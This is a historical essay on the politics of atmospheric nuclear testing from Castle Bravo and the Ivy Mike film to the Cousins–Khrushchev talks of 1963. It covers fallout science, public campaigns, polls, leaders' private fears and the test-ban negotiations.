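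The Atomic Energy Commission's *Film on Operation Ivy*, an internal paper from December 1953, describes what officials cut from the film. They removed everything about the bomb's design and about King, a large fission bomb tested in the same series. They also removed each mention of Mike's yield, but kept pictures from which a specialist could calculate it, because the film would have been useless without them. The Commission's information staff wanted a full public release soon after the conference. *Fortune* had already described the film's contents, and the staff thought the government would look bad if it withheld something it had declared harmless.

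Other officials were more cautious. On 12 February 1954 Strauss (1954) told a White House adviser that the film now had further cuts and new material to promote civil defence. A week later a board that coordinated foreign policy and propaganda advised postponing the public showing. In a memorandum included in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Release of Operation Ivy Film* (1954), the board predicted that Soviet propaganda would use the film as evidence of American war-mongering. Eisenhower and his National Security Council approved the release anyway. The president's press secretary, Hagerty (1954), wrote on 26 March that the film would be released on 7 April, but it came out on 1 April. In *Declassifying the Ivy Mike film (1953)*, Wellerstein (2012) suspects, but isn't certain, that publicity about Bravo forced the government to release it.

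Critics disliked the film. Jack Gould of the *New York Times* complained that it treated a turning point in history like an episode of *Racket Squad*, a crime series whose star also narrated the film. *Time* objected to the "theatrical hokum" and found the security cuts confusing. The pictures were still powerful. Officials had not meant to distribute the film overseas, but about 8 million people in Britain watched it two days later. The commentary of a British newsreel, *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1954), described the force on screen as leading to "progress and peace or oblivion".

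However, viewers saw an explosion over an empty atoll, filmed from a safe distance. They could be awed by it and still think the bomb would matter only in a war. Distance had also been a problem in 1952, when about 35 million Americans watched a live atomic test on television. According to *Live from Nevada, It's an A-Bomb Test*, many telephoned the networks to say that it was too quick and too far away to be exciting.

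The *Lucky Dragon* incident had identifiable victims, though there were hardly any pictures of an explosion. The crew were fishermen with families, from a country at peace with the United States, and they fell ill while doing their ordinary work. A person in Osaka or St. Louis was unlikely to stand near a test but might well eat tuna or drink milk, which fallout could contaminate even in peacetime.

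The effects of the film and the fallout are hard to separate, because the hospital reports, Strauss's remark and the broadcast all came within three weeks. On 2 April Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. The National Security Archive treats his appeal as a result of Bravo, and Wellerstein lists it among the reactions to the film. Both readings are plausible. But the campaigns of the next eight years focused mostly on contaminated food and children's health, concerns that came from the fallout story.

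### Measuring what nobody could see

People cannot see, taste or smell fallout, but instruments detect it easily. Each radioactive atom gives off a particle or a ray when it decays, and a counter can register these one at a time, so scientists can find amounts far too small for ordinary chemical tests. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954), an attack on the tests written under a pseudonym, mentions fogged photographic film and radioactive rain as hints of fallout before Bravo. After Bravo, scientists could tell people how much of a named substance was in their own food.

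People worried most about strontium-90, which forms when uranium and plutonium atoms split. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so living things absorb both. Strontium-90 falls on pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of it passes into their milk. When people drink the milk, part of the strontium-90 ends up in their bones, where it irradiates the bone and the marrow that makes blood cells. Children absorb more because their bones are growing.

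Half of any amount of strontium-90 decays in about 29 years, so about 79 percent of what fell in 1954 was still radioactive in 1964. The body removes some strontium-90 sooner as it slowly replaces its bone, but a child could carry part of it into adult life.

The Atomic Energy Commission had been studying strontium-90 from fallout since 1953 in a secret programme called Project Sunshine, whose scientists collected human bones from many countries, including those of stillborn babies. In 1957, J. Laurence Kulp and his colleagues reported in *Science* that the average person carried about one ten-thousandth of the amount then considered permissible for radiation workers. Young children carried several times the average. Officials found the average reassuring, while critics pointed to the higher levels in children and noted that both figures were rising.

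In St. Louis, scientists and citizens in the Committee for Nuclear Information, among them the biologist Barry Commoner, decided to collect evidence that families could provide. They started the Baby Tooth Survey in December 1958, with the physician Louise Reiss as its first director. The crown of a milk tooth forms in the months around birth, so it records the strontium-90 in the diet of the mother and baby at that time.

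Parents sent in each tooth with a card that gave the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy and how she had fed the baby. The child got a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science". The scientists sorted the teeth by type and date of birth and pooled them, since one tooth holds too little strontium-90 to measure well. They reduced each batch to ash, separated out the strontium and measured its radiation. By 1970 the survey had collected about 300,000 teeth.

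Reiss published the survey's first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about fifty times as much as those born in 1950. However, the 1950 amount was tiny, and the survey measured exposure rather than disease.

People often credit the survey with helping to end open-air testing, but its timing limits how much it could have helped. Children begin to lose their milk teeth at about six, so the 1961 results described fallout from the early 1950s. The fifty-fold figure came well after the 1963 treaty. Before the treaty, the survey's influence came from a smaller upward trend and from the collection of teeth, which brought the subject into schools and tens of thousands of homes.

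### From petitions to a movement

The first mass campaign took place in Japan. In Tokyo's Suginami ward, a woman from a fish market appealed to a meeting at a community centre, and residents began collecting signatures against the hydrogen bomb. Fishmongers had a direct interest because customers had stopped buying tuna. *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing* (Mizukawa and Shimotaka, 2025) reports that campaigners in Hiroshima Prefecture, which had about two million people, had gathered more than 890,000 signatures by 6 August 1954. By the summer of 1955, when Hiroshima hosted a world conference against nuclear weapons, the national total had passed 30 million, roughly a third of the population.

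Japan's government did not adopt its public's demands. On 9 April 1954 Foreign Minister Katsuo Okazaki told an audience including the American ambassador that he would not ask the United States to stop testing, because the tests protected Japan too. By October his ministry was asking Washington to move its tests as far away as possible or make them smaller, which was much less than the petitioners wanted.

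On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed a few days before his death. Nine other scientists signed it too, including Rotblat and the chemist Linus Pauling. It cited the Japanese fishermen as proof that a hydrogen bomb could spread death over a much wider area than anyone had supposed, and warned that a war with many such bombs might end the human race. It mainly urged governments to give up war, with an agreement to renounce hydrogen bombs as a first step. The manifesto used fallout as evidence of what a war would do, whereas most later campaigners objected to the tests themselves. The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met.

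Fallout became an issue in American electoral politics in 1956. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed in April that the United States take the lead in stopping hydrogen bomb tests, and in October he made strontium-90 a theme of his campaign. Eisenhower's administration correctly answered that strontium-90 comes from fission, so small atomic bombs produce it too. This exposed a weakness in Stevenson's proposal, which covered only large bombs. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, then publicly praised the idea, which did not help Stevenson. He lost heavily, though he would probably have lost to Eisenhower on any platform.

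The campaigns grew quickly after that. In April 1957 the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer broadcast an appeal from Oslo against nuclear testing. The next month, in St. Louis, Pauling drafted a petition with Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon calling for an international agreement to stop the tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks, and in January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from dozens of countries. A Senate subcommittee later demanded to know who had helped him collect the signatures.

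The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) introduced itself with a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* in November 1957. Its founders had expected it to be a small, temporary committee, but by the following summer it had about 25,000 members. In 1962 it published the words "Dr. Spock is worried" under a photograph of Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known children's doctor, looking down at a little girl.

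Women Strike for Peace began on 1 November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Women in about sixty American cities left their homes and jobs for the day to march and lobby officials. The organisers estimated that 50,000 took part, which may be too high. The women presented themselves as ordinary mothers, and in one of their slogans they called for pure milk instead of poison. They were much harder to portray as subversive than Pauling had been, although a congressional committee tried a year later.

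### The argument over small doses

Officials accepted that large doses of radiation kill, but argued that the doses from testing were too small to matter. In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission compared the average American's exposure from all tests so far with a single chest X-ray. Willard Libby, a chemist and the commission's leading scientific spokesman, replied to Schweitzer in 1957 that people accept much greater risks in everyday life, and that falling behind the Soviet Union would be more dangerous than fallout. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, and his colleague Albert Latter compared the risk with that of being an ounce overweight.

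These comparisons left two questions open. One was whether a small dose of radiation does any harm. Fallout might injure nobody outside the worst areas if radiation is harmless below some threshold, but every addition to the dose causes some cancers if harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest levels. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis argued in *Science* that the leukaemia figures for Hiroshima survivors and other exposed groups fitted proportional harm. The data could not settle the question, and scientists still disagree about the effects of the lowest doses.

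The other question was whether to judge fallout by the risk to each person or by the total number of deaths. Suppose fallout gave each person an additional 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from cancer. Nobody would notice such a risk in their own life, but it would mean 1,700 deaths among the 170 million Americans of the late 1950s. Libby and Pauling could have agreed on both numbers and still disagreed about whether to test. Pauling stressed that the victims had not consented and that many lived in countries without the bomb, while Libby thought the tests prevented something worse.

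Later research partly supported both sides. Burr and Montford cite a study that the National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control completed in 2001, which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, or roughly one for every 15,000 people living there in the late 1950s. The individual risk was small, as officials said, but testing probably killed thousands of people despite their assurance that it did no harm. The estimate assumes that harm is proportional to dose, because nobody can identify the victims among the far larger number of people who die of cancer anyway.

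The campaigners were right to worry about milk but probably focused on the wrong substance. Iodine-131 also passes from grass to milk, and it collects in the thyroid, especially in children. Its half-life is only eight days, so it delivers a concentrated dose within weeks. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, most of them treatable. The Commission's scientists did not look closely at iodine until the 1960s.

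The National Cancer Institute has estimated that fallout might account for up to 1.6 percent of all cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970, according to the National Security Archive. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae, the estimate is 55 percent.

### What Americans told the pollsters

When Gallup asked Americans in 1955 what "fallout" meant, fewer than one in five could explain it. By the spring of 1957, about half thought fallout was a real danger. The table gives approximate results from Gallup's questions about testing.

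| Date | What Gallup asked | Share against testing |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Should the United States stop hydrogen bomb tests? | 20% |
| October 1956 | The same, during Stevenson's campaign | 25% |
| April 1957 | Should it stop if all other countries, including Russia, do? | 63% |
| April 1958 | Should it stop, now that the Soviet Union has announced a halt? | 30% |
| Late 1959 | Should the powers extend their moratorium for another year? | 77% |
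| July 1961 | Should the United States resume testing? | 25% |
| November 1961 | Should it resume tests in the atmosphere? | 45% |
| March 1962 | The same | 25% |

The rise from 25 to 63 percent is weak evidence that Schweitzer, Pauling and worried mothers changed public opinion. Schweitzer's broadcast came only in April 1957 and Pauling's petition in May, and the poll question had changed. In 1957 Gallup asked about a halt that would bind every country. A year later it asked about an American halt with only a Soviet promise as assurance, and support fell by half, although public fear of fallout had not eased. Most Americans wanted the tests to end if the Soviet Union really stopped too, but they were unwilling to take its word for it.

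The polls of 1961 and 1962 are harder for the campaigners to explain. A majority of Americans wanted to resume testing even before the Soviet Union did so in September 1961. When Gallup asked specifically about atmospheric tests that November, the public split almost evenly, which suggests that fallout mattered to many people. But opinion moved towards testing that winter, after a large series of Soviet tests that included the biggest nuclear explosion in history. In March 1962 about two thirds supported resuming atmospheric tests, and the United States resumed them in April.

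## Did leaders need the public to frighten them?

Heads of government learned about the hydrogen bomb from secret films, briefings and estimates of the dead, often before voters knew enough to ask about it. If these persuaded leaders to cooperate, the petitions and marches of the 1950s mattered less than campaigners believed. American, British and Soviet papers show that leaders were often alarmed in private, but also that the same leaders approved more and larger weapons. Alarm alone therefore can't explain why any of them later accepted a limit.

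### What Eisenhower and Churchill learned

In November 1952 an Atomic Energy Commission official brought President-elect Dwight Eisenhower a secret report that the first hydrogen device had destroyed an island. According to the Commission's official historians, Eisenhower saw no need to build enough destructive power to destroy everything. The official film of the test was also meant for him, but we can't infer from that how he reacted to it.

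Eisenhower warned the United Nations about the danger of nuclear weapons in December 1953 and proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan for the nuclear powers to put some of their bomb material into an international pool for peaceful use. But in April 1954, during the uproar over Castle Bravo, his Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a halt to testing. According to the National Security Archive, they argued that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. They conceded that a halt might bring a brief political advantage.

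From the mid-1950s a small secret staff, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, briefed the president each year on what a nuclear war would do. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarises its reports. The 1958 briefing described a war in 1961 in which 553 Soviet weapons killed 50 million of 179 million Americans. The American reply targeted every city of more than 25,000 people, put 100 megatons on Moscow, and killed 196 million people within a month. The staff still judged that "the balance of strength" would favour the United States afterwards.

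Eisenhower thought this amount of destruction was about right and more would be wrong, because there was "a human limit" to what people could endure. He asked for a study of which targets would best deter an attack. The staff recommended a mixture of military sites and cities, with a 90 percent chance of doing the intended damage to each. Their study became the basis of the first unified American war plan in 1960. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, considered the plan excessive. The historian David Rosenberg found that Eisenhower told an aide the plan frightened the devil out of him. Eisenhower approved it anyway. During his presidency, the American stockpile grew from fewer than 1,000 warheads to more than 18,000.

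In February 1954 Winston Churchill, then in his last term as British prime minister, read a newspaper report of a speech by Sterling Cole, an American congressman, describing the crater left by the 1952 test. In March he wrote to Eisenhower that four or five such bombs would wipe out several million Londoners. A year later he told the House of Commons that after Cole's speech "the entire foundation of human affairs was revolutionised". So even a prime minister's private fear could begin with information available to any newspaper reader. Churchill pressed for a summit with the Soviet leaders, and in 1954 he also decided to build a British hydrogen bomb. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, traces that decision through to the tests of 1957.

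### The Strath report

The British government also wanted to know what hydrogen bombs would do to Britain. A Cabinet committee asked William Strath, who ran the government's war-planning secretariat, to find out. His group worked through the winter of 1954–55 and warned of "total war in a sense not hitherto conceived", as quoted in British Online Archives' *A threat of the utmost gravity to our survival as a nation*. They assumed an attack with ten hydrogen bombs and estimated that it would kill up to 12 million of Britain's roughly 51 million people, three million of them through radiation, and seriously injure another four million, according to Wikipedia's *Strath Committee*.

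On 25 March 1955, Norman Brook, the Cabinet Secretary, recorded the response of senior officials in a note (The National Archives, *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*, 1955). They accepted the findings and recommended that departments stop preparing for a war without hydrogen bombs and give up the idea that British factories could supply a long one. Regional headquarters should be ready to govern alone if London was destroyed, and the country should disperse its stocks of oil and food. Departments could go on assuming about seven days' warning of an attack in their plans, though Brook reminded them that they might not get it.

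The officials also advised ministers not to "seek to impress the public with the dangers of thermo-nuclear war" until they could offer some protection. Ministers already had the numbers, so this was close to the reverse of a frightened public educating its rulers. The report stayed secret until 2002. Nothing in Brook's note concerns an agreement with Moscow, but a home defence committee was an unlikely place to propose one.

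### A sentence Moscow took back

On 12 March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in an election speech that war with modern weapons "would mean the end of world civilization". Soviet leaders had always taught that another world war would destroy capitalism and that communism would survive, and TIME's *The Cold War* reported that Malenkov's statement was new to the Russian people. Anastas Mikoyan, another senior leader, kept to the old line the same day, saying that Soviet bombs deterred aggressors.

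That month four leading scientists in the Soviet bomb project, including its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, drafted an article on the same danger. The historians Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok quote it at length in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). The scientists wrote that one bomb could destroy every house within 10 to 15 kilometres and that defence was practically impossible. They also claimed that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would end life on Earth, which was much too pessimistic. They called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. On 1 April the minister responsible for the project, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sent the draft to Nikita Khrushchev, the party's First Secretary, with copies to Malenkov and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Malyshev suggested publishing it under the names of scientists who had nothing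 to do with bombs.

The physicists' draft appears to have been written after Malenkov's speech. It mentions two American hydrogen bomb explosions that spring, and the second took place on 27 March, two weeks after he spoke. Smirnov and Zubok think it probable that Kurchatov or Malyshev had already told Malenkov the substance, though they cite no document that proves it. Newspaper stories were also reaching Moscow at the same time as the secret advice. Malenkov spoke one day after news broke that Bravo had forced evacuations, and the physicists were reading the news too, since they cited the *Lucky Dragon*.

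The physicists also had a propaganda purpose. They presented the article as a reply to Atoms for Peace, arguing that power stations would produce plutonium for more bombs, and Soviet diplomats later used these arguments to reject Eisenhower's plan. The warning may still have been sincere, since a Soviet scientist who wanted a hearing for an unwelcome idea had good reason to combine it with an attack on Washington.

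Khrushchev or Molotov, or both, presumably blocked publication. By late April they had forced Malenkov to announce that any atomic attack would end in the collapse of capitalism. They returned to the subject the following January, as recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955). Khrushchev complained that foreign communists had mistaken Malenkov's sentence for party policy. Molotov called such talk "gibberish" and was annoyed that the Italian communist leader, Palmiro Togliatti, had repeated it. He asked why they should build socialism at all if everyone was going to die, and said they might as well hand out coffins.

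Malenkov lost the premiership within days. His view of nuclear war was only one of the charges against him, and his rivals spent much more of that session on his friendship with Lavrentiy Beria, the executed police chief, and his policy towards Germany. Still, the argument about morale was probably more than a pretext. A NATO paper from that year, held by the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, interpreted the new official line as an effort to restore people's confidence that communism would win.

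### Khrushchev's sleepless nights

Khrushchev later recalled that when he became First Secretary in September 1953 and "learned all the facts of nuclear power", he couldn't sleep for several days. PBS connects this remark with his first full briefing. In the version that the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal published, Khrushchev said he slept again once he had decided that nobody could ever use the weapons, but added that the Soviet Union must still be prepared.

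The January 1955 transcript is hard to reconcile with this recollection. Sixteen months after those bad nights, Khrushchev was condemning Malenkov for saying in public roughly what Khrushchev later claimed to have concluded in private. He may have embellished the story later, or he may have hidden his opinion because attacking Malenkov was useful. Smirnov and Zubok leave the question open. Even the foreword to Khrushchev's memoirs warns of evasions and distortions, and this recollection flatters him by making him look humane and far-sighted before any treaty existed.

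Khrushchev's actions after he defeated Malenkov are better evidence. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month. Zhukov replied that he personally favoured getting rid of the weapons, and Smirnov and Zubok are sure that he spoke with Khrushchev's consent. In September 1954 Zhukov had supervised an exercise in which an aircraft dropped a 20-kiloton bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at the site. In 1956 a party congress dropped the doctrine that another world war was inevitable. Two years later Khrushchev approved articles by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who estimated that each megaton tested in the air might eventually kill 10,000 people.

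But in November 1955, four months after Geneva, the Soviet Union tested its first megaton-range hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Khrushchev said he hoped nobody would ever explode such bombs over cities, then added, "Let them affect the nerves of those who want to unleash war" (TIME's *Foreign Relations*). A year later, Moscow pressed Britain and France to leave Egypt by reminding them that its rockets could reach them. They left, mostly because of American financial pressure, but Mikoyan boasted to the Central Committee that the threat had decided the matter. Khrushchev's son-in-law, Aleksei Adzhubei, said in an interview kept by the National Security Archive that he constantly felt the country should become a superpower like America, and that its missiles gave it the chance.

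### Kennedy's briefing

John F. Kennedy heard his first report from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee on 20 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The officers described a hypothetical surprise Soviet attack in the autumn of 1963 that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright and spread fallout over as much as 71 percent of the country's homes. After a month, 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China.

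Writers often quote Kennedy's reaction: "And we call ourselves the human race." The quote comes from the 1990 memoir of his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the National Security Archive says only that Kennedy may have made the remark after this briefing. The surviving notes from the day are sketchy, but they record Kennedy telling everyone to keep the meeting secret. Rusk had little reason to invent the line, but he was recalling it 29 years later, and it doesn't show what Kennedy thought he should do.

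Five days later he asked Congress for about $3.2 billion more for the armed forces and for a programme of fallout shelters. The Berlin crisis is enough to explain that request without the briefing. The next year's report was less discouraging, finding that the United States would come out ahead. In September 1963 the staff concluded for the first time that neither country could avoid terrible losses, even by striking first, and Kennedy spoke of a "nuclear stalemate". The United States had already signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty by then, so this finding cannot have led Kennedy to agree to it.

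### Why dread did not mean limits

None of these men was necessarily being hypocritical. Someone who believes nuclear war would be a catastrophe has reason never to start one and to make sure the other side never does. In the 1950s, the usual way to deter the other side was to have enough bombs, on enough bases, that some would survive a surprise attack, so more fear could easily have produced a larger arsenal. The Net Evaluation staff concluded from their own estimates that enough weapons had to survive such an attack, and they kept recommending better warning systems, protected missiles and bombers on constant alert.

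To accept a limit, a leader also has to believe that the rival will keep the bargain, or that he will catch any cheating before it matters. Casualty estimates don't show either. The Joint Chiefs opposed a test halt because they thought Moscow would exploit it, so reading the Strath report might not have changed their minds.

Private fear changed some official thinking about war. It probably helped end the Soviet doctrine that another world war was inevitable, and it led British officials to advise against planning for a long war of production. It also seems to have made leaders more careful once a war looked close, and the best evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis.

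### Cuba, October 1962

The Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to protect its ally from an American invasion and partly because it had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. American aircraft photographed the sites in October. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and Khrushchev wrote to him on 24 October about "the abyss of a world nuclear-missile war", as Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) recounts.

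The worst day was 27 October. Fidel Castro, expecting an invasion, had just urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans landed. A Soviet missile crew, acting without permission from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Another U-2 got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles went to escort it home. Khrushchev pointed out afterwards that his forces could have mistaken the lost plane for a bomber.

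American destroyer crews dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped talk him out of using it. The torpedo's presence is well established, but the account of the argument rests mainly on Orlov's memory, and other submarine veterans have doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

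Kennedy held off retaliating for the lost plane. That evening he offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles in Turkey would also be removed. Khrushchev accepted the next day. Both leaders had taken gambles that led to the crisis, but they made concessions to end it before public pressure could have forced them to. Neither fully controlled the people holding the weapons, so the leaders' own fear did not protect against mistakes by a frightened captain or a lost pilot.

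### The letters afterwards

Khrushchev and Kennedy connected Cuba with a test ban almost at once. On 27 October 1962, Khrushchev wrote that a settlement might "facilitate a nuclear test ban agreement" (letter posted by the University of Groningen). The next day he wrote, "Both you and we understand what kind of weapons these are" (*Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962*). Kennedy replied the same day that "as we step back from danger" they should give priority to the issues of nuclear proliferation and a test ban (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*).

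These letters were written during the crisis, so they are better evidence than any memoir. But Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's message of 28 October to the world, and each man wanted to look like the one who had saved the peace, so the letters were not private admissions. The test ban talks had also begun before the crisis.

In December Khrushchev wrote that with Cuba settled they could now solve the "far simpler" question of testing. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that perhaps only those who control the weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring". Most of his letter, though, was about how to tell small underground tests from earthquakes. Instruments could not always do this, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It had reduced its demand from between twelve and twenty visits a year to between eight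 and ten. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had offered two to four, but Kennedy denied it.

Khrushchev was offering two or three inspections a year, a number Moscow had hinted at earlier. He worried that inspectors would spy, and Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions on their journey to a site. They also disagreed about where to put automatic earthquake detectors. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of them, but wrote that he still considered inspections unnecessary and would allow them only for the sake of an agreement. Kennedy was still asking for at least eight inspections a year.

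## Did fear of fallout produce the 1963 test ban?

In January 1963, after more than four years of negotiations over nuclear tests, Kennedy and Khrushchev were still arguing about inspections. The treaty their governments signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that anyone wanted inspectors for. Western governments had offered Khrushchev roughly the same ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he had refused each time. Fear of fallout may explain why governments began negotiating, but to explain the treaty we also need to know why Khrushchev changed his mind.

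### Why testing stopped in 1958

Eisenhower worried about criticism of the tests long before he acted on it. In May 1954, two months after Castle Bravo, he told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and suggested that a moratorium might put the Russians on the spot. Lewis Strauss and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and Burr and Montford report that Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

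As the pressure grew, Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban in September 1956, citing people's concern about radiation. When weapons scientists urged him to keep testing in 1957, he answered that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". A year later he complained that testing was "not evil" but that people had come to believe it was. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* collects these remarks to argue that protest forced the government to retreat. The remarks are good evidence because Eisenhower plainly resented the pressure and had no reason to exaggerate it to his own scientists.

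Much of the opinion that worried Eisenhower was foreign. In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned a group of advisers that the United States might lose Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies. He asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

Fear of fallout had been widespread for a year or more by then, so something else must explain the timing. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally, and Washington had to respond. Eisenhower also had new advisers, independent scientists he had brought into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In March a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe gave him reason to think that a halt, already popular, would carry little military risk. It told him that the United States would probably be ahead in nearly every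 class of weapon by the end of the year, and that a combination of monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could police a ban.

That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva, at the Conference of Experts, to work out how to detect secret tests. An explosion in the open air sends a pressure wave through the atmosphere, gives off a burst of radio waves and leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. An underground explosion may produce only a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. The scientists concluded that about 170 control posts could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors.

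The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Strauss, who had just left the Atomic Energy Commission, objected. Eisenhower told him that the Commission's policy "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can push an American government into arms talks. The moratorium supports his argument. Eisenhower's own scientists had come to see little military gain in more tests, and testing was by then doing serious political harm. The campaigns contributed a good deal to that harm, though it took Bethe's panel and the Soviet halt to make it decisive.

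### The trouble with earthquakes

The three governments began negotiating in Geneva on 31 October 1958. Within weeks the Americans had new data from bombs they had exploded underground that autumn. Air Force analysts concluded that small tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than the experts had thought. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. In January 1959 the Americans presented the new findings, and the Soviet delegation refused to reopen the technical questions.

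Albert Latter, the physicist who had dismissed the risk of fallout alongside Edward Teller, then found a way to cheat on a test ban by hiding underground tests. A bomb set off in a large enough cavity pushes less hard on the surrounding rock, so the tremor is weaker. In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that in theory a 100-kiloton test might look like a half-kiloton one. Hiding even 10 kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, and some advisers doubted that anyone could dig one. But Kistiakowsky was also using the inflated earthquake figures, which implied that the United States would have to inspect about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year to have much chance of catching a series of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests "appeared impossible".

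In January 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Commission, had already suggested banning tests in the atmosphere and leaving underground tests until somebody had solved verification. Dulles thought this politically impossible. Even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept a full ban on American terms, he argued, Washington had to keep proposing one or take the blame for ending the talks. Public pressure had helped to start the negotiations, but it also made the eventual compromise harder to propose. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also objected to McCone's idea, because new countries could still build bombs by testing underground.

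Eisenhower overcame these doubts in April. The table lists the main offers that followed, leaving aside those for a full ban alone.

| Date | Offer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | United States and Britain: no tests in the atmosphere up to 50 km | The Soviet Union refuses and asks for a full ban |
| February 1960 | United States: no tests except small ones underground | The Soviet Union agrees if the small ones also pause during joint research |
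| September 1961 | United States and Britain: no tests in the atmosphere, with each country using its own detectors | The Soviet Union refuses |
| November 1961 | Soviet Union: no tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water, and an indefinite pause underground without inspectors | The United States and Britain refuse |
| August 1962 | United States and Britain: either a full ban with inspections or a ban that leaves out underground tests | The Soviet Union refuses both |
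| July 1963 | Soviet Union: a ban that leaves out underground tests | The United States and Britain agree |

The negotiators came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. They had yet to settle the number of inspections and the length of a pause in underground tests, and left both to a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. In July the Soviet delegation offered three inspections a year, while the Americans and British wanted twenty.

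By the summer of 1961, American and Soviet military leaders were pressing to resume nuclear tests. Most Americans polled also favoured testing, but Kennedy hesitated because of the reaction he expected at the United Nations. Khrushchev tested first, on 1 September, during the Berlin crisis. After the third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests and told his UN ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, that the Russians had "spit in our eye three times". Khrushchev later exploded a 50-megaton bomb despite the General Assembly's request that he not do so.

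Kennedy waited almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 before he resumed American tests in the atmosphere. Even then he worried that newspapers would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada, and he wanted the test there held at the end of the series. Public opinion somewhat influenced when and where he tested, but it did not stop him. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

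### Cousins and the Moscow talks

In 1962 an American research programme called Vela showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Air Force had supposed. The two sides were now arguing over a handful of on-site inspections a year. William Foster, who led the American side at the talks in New York in January 1963, had Kennedy's permission to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three.

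Khrushchev still believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered him fewer on-site inspections than Kennedy was now demanding. Dean denied it and his interpreter supported him, but the Americans had kept no record of the conversation. According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues in Moscow to accept two or three inspections, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

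Norman Cousins, who edited the *Saturday Review* and co-chaired the anti-testing group SANE, helped repair the damage. He had first visited Khrushchev in December 1962 on behalf of Pope John XXIII, and had passed on Kennedy's assurance that he wanted a test ban. In April 1963 he went back at Kennedy's request and talked with Khrushchev for six hours at a country house. Khrushchev finally accepted that the quarrel over numbers was "an honest misunderstanding", but said that Kennedy had to make the next move.

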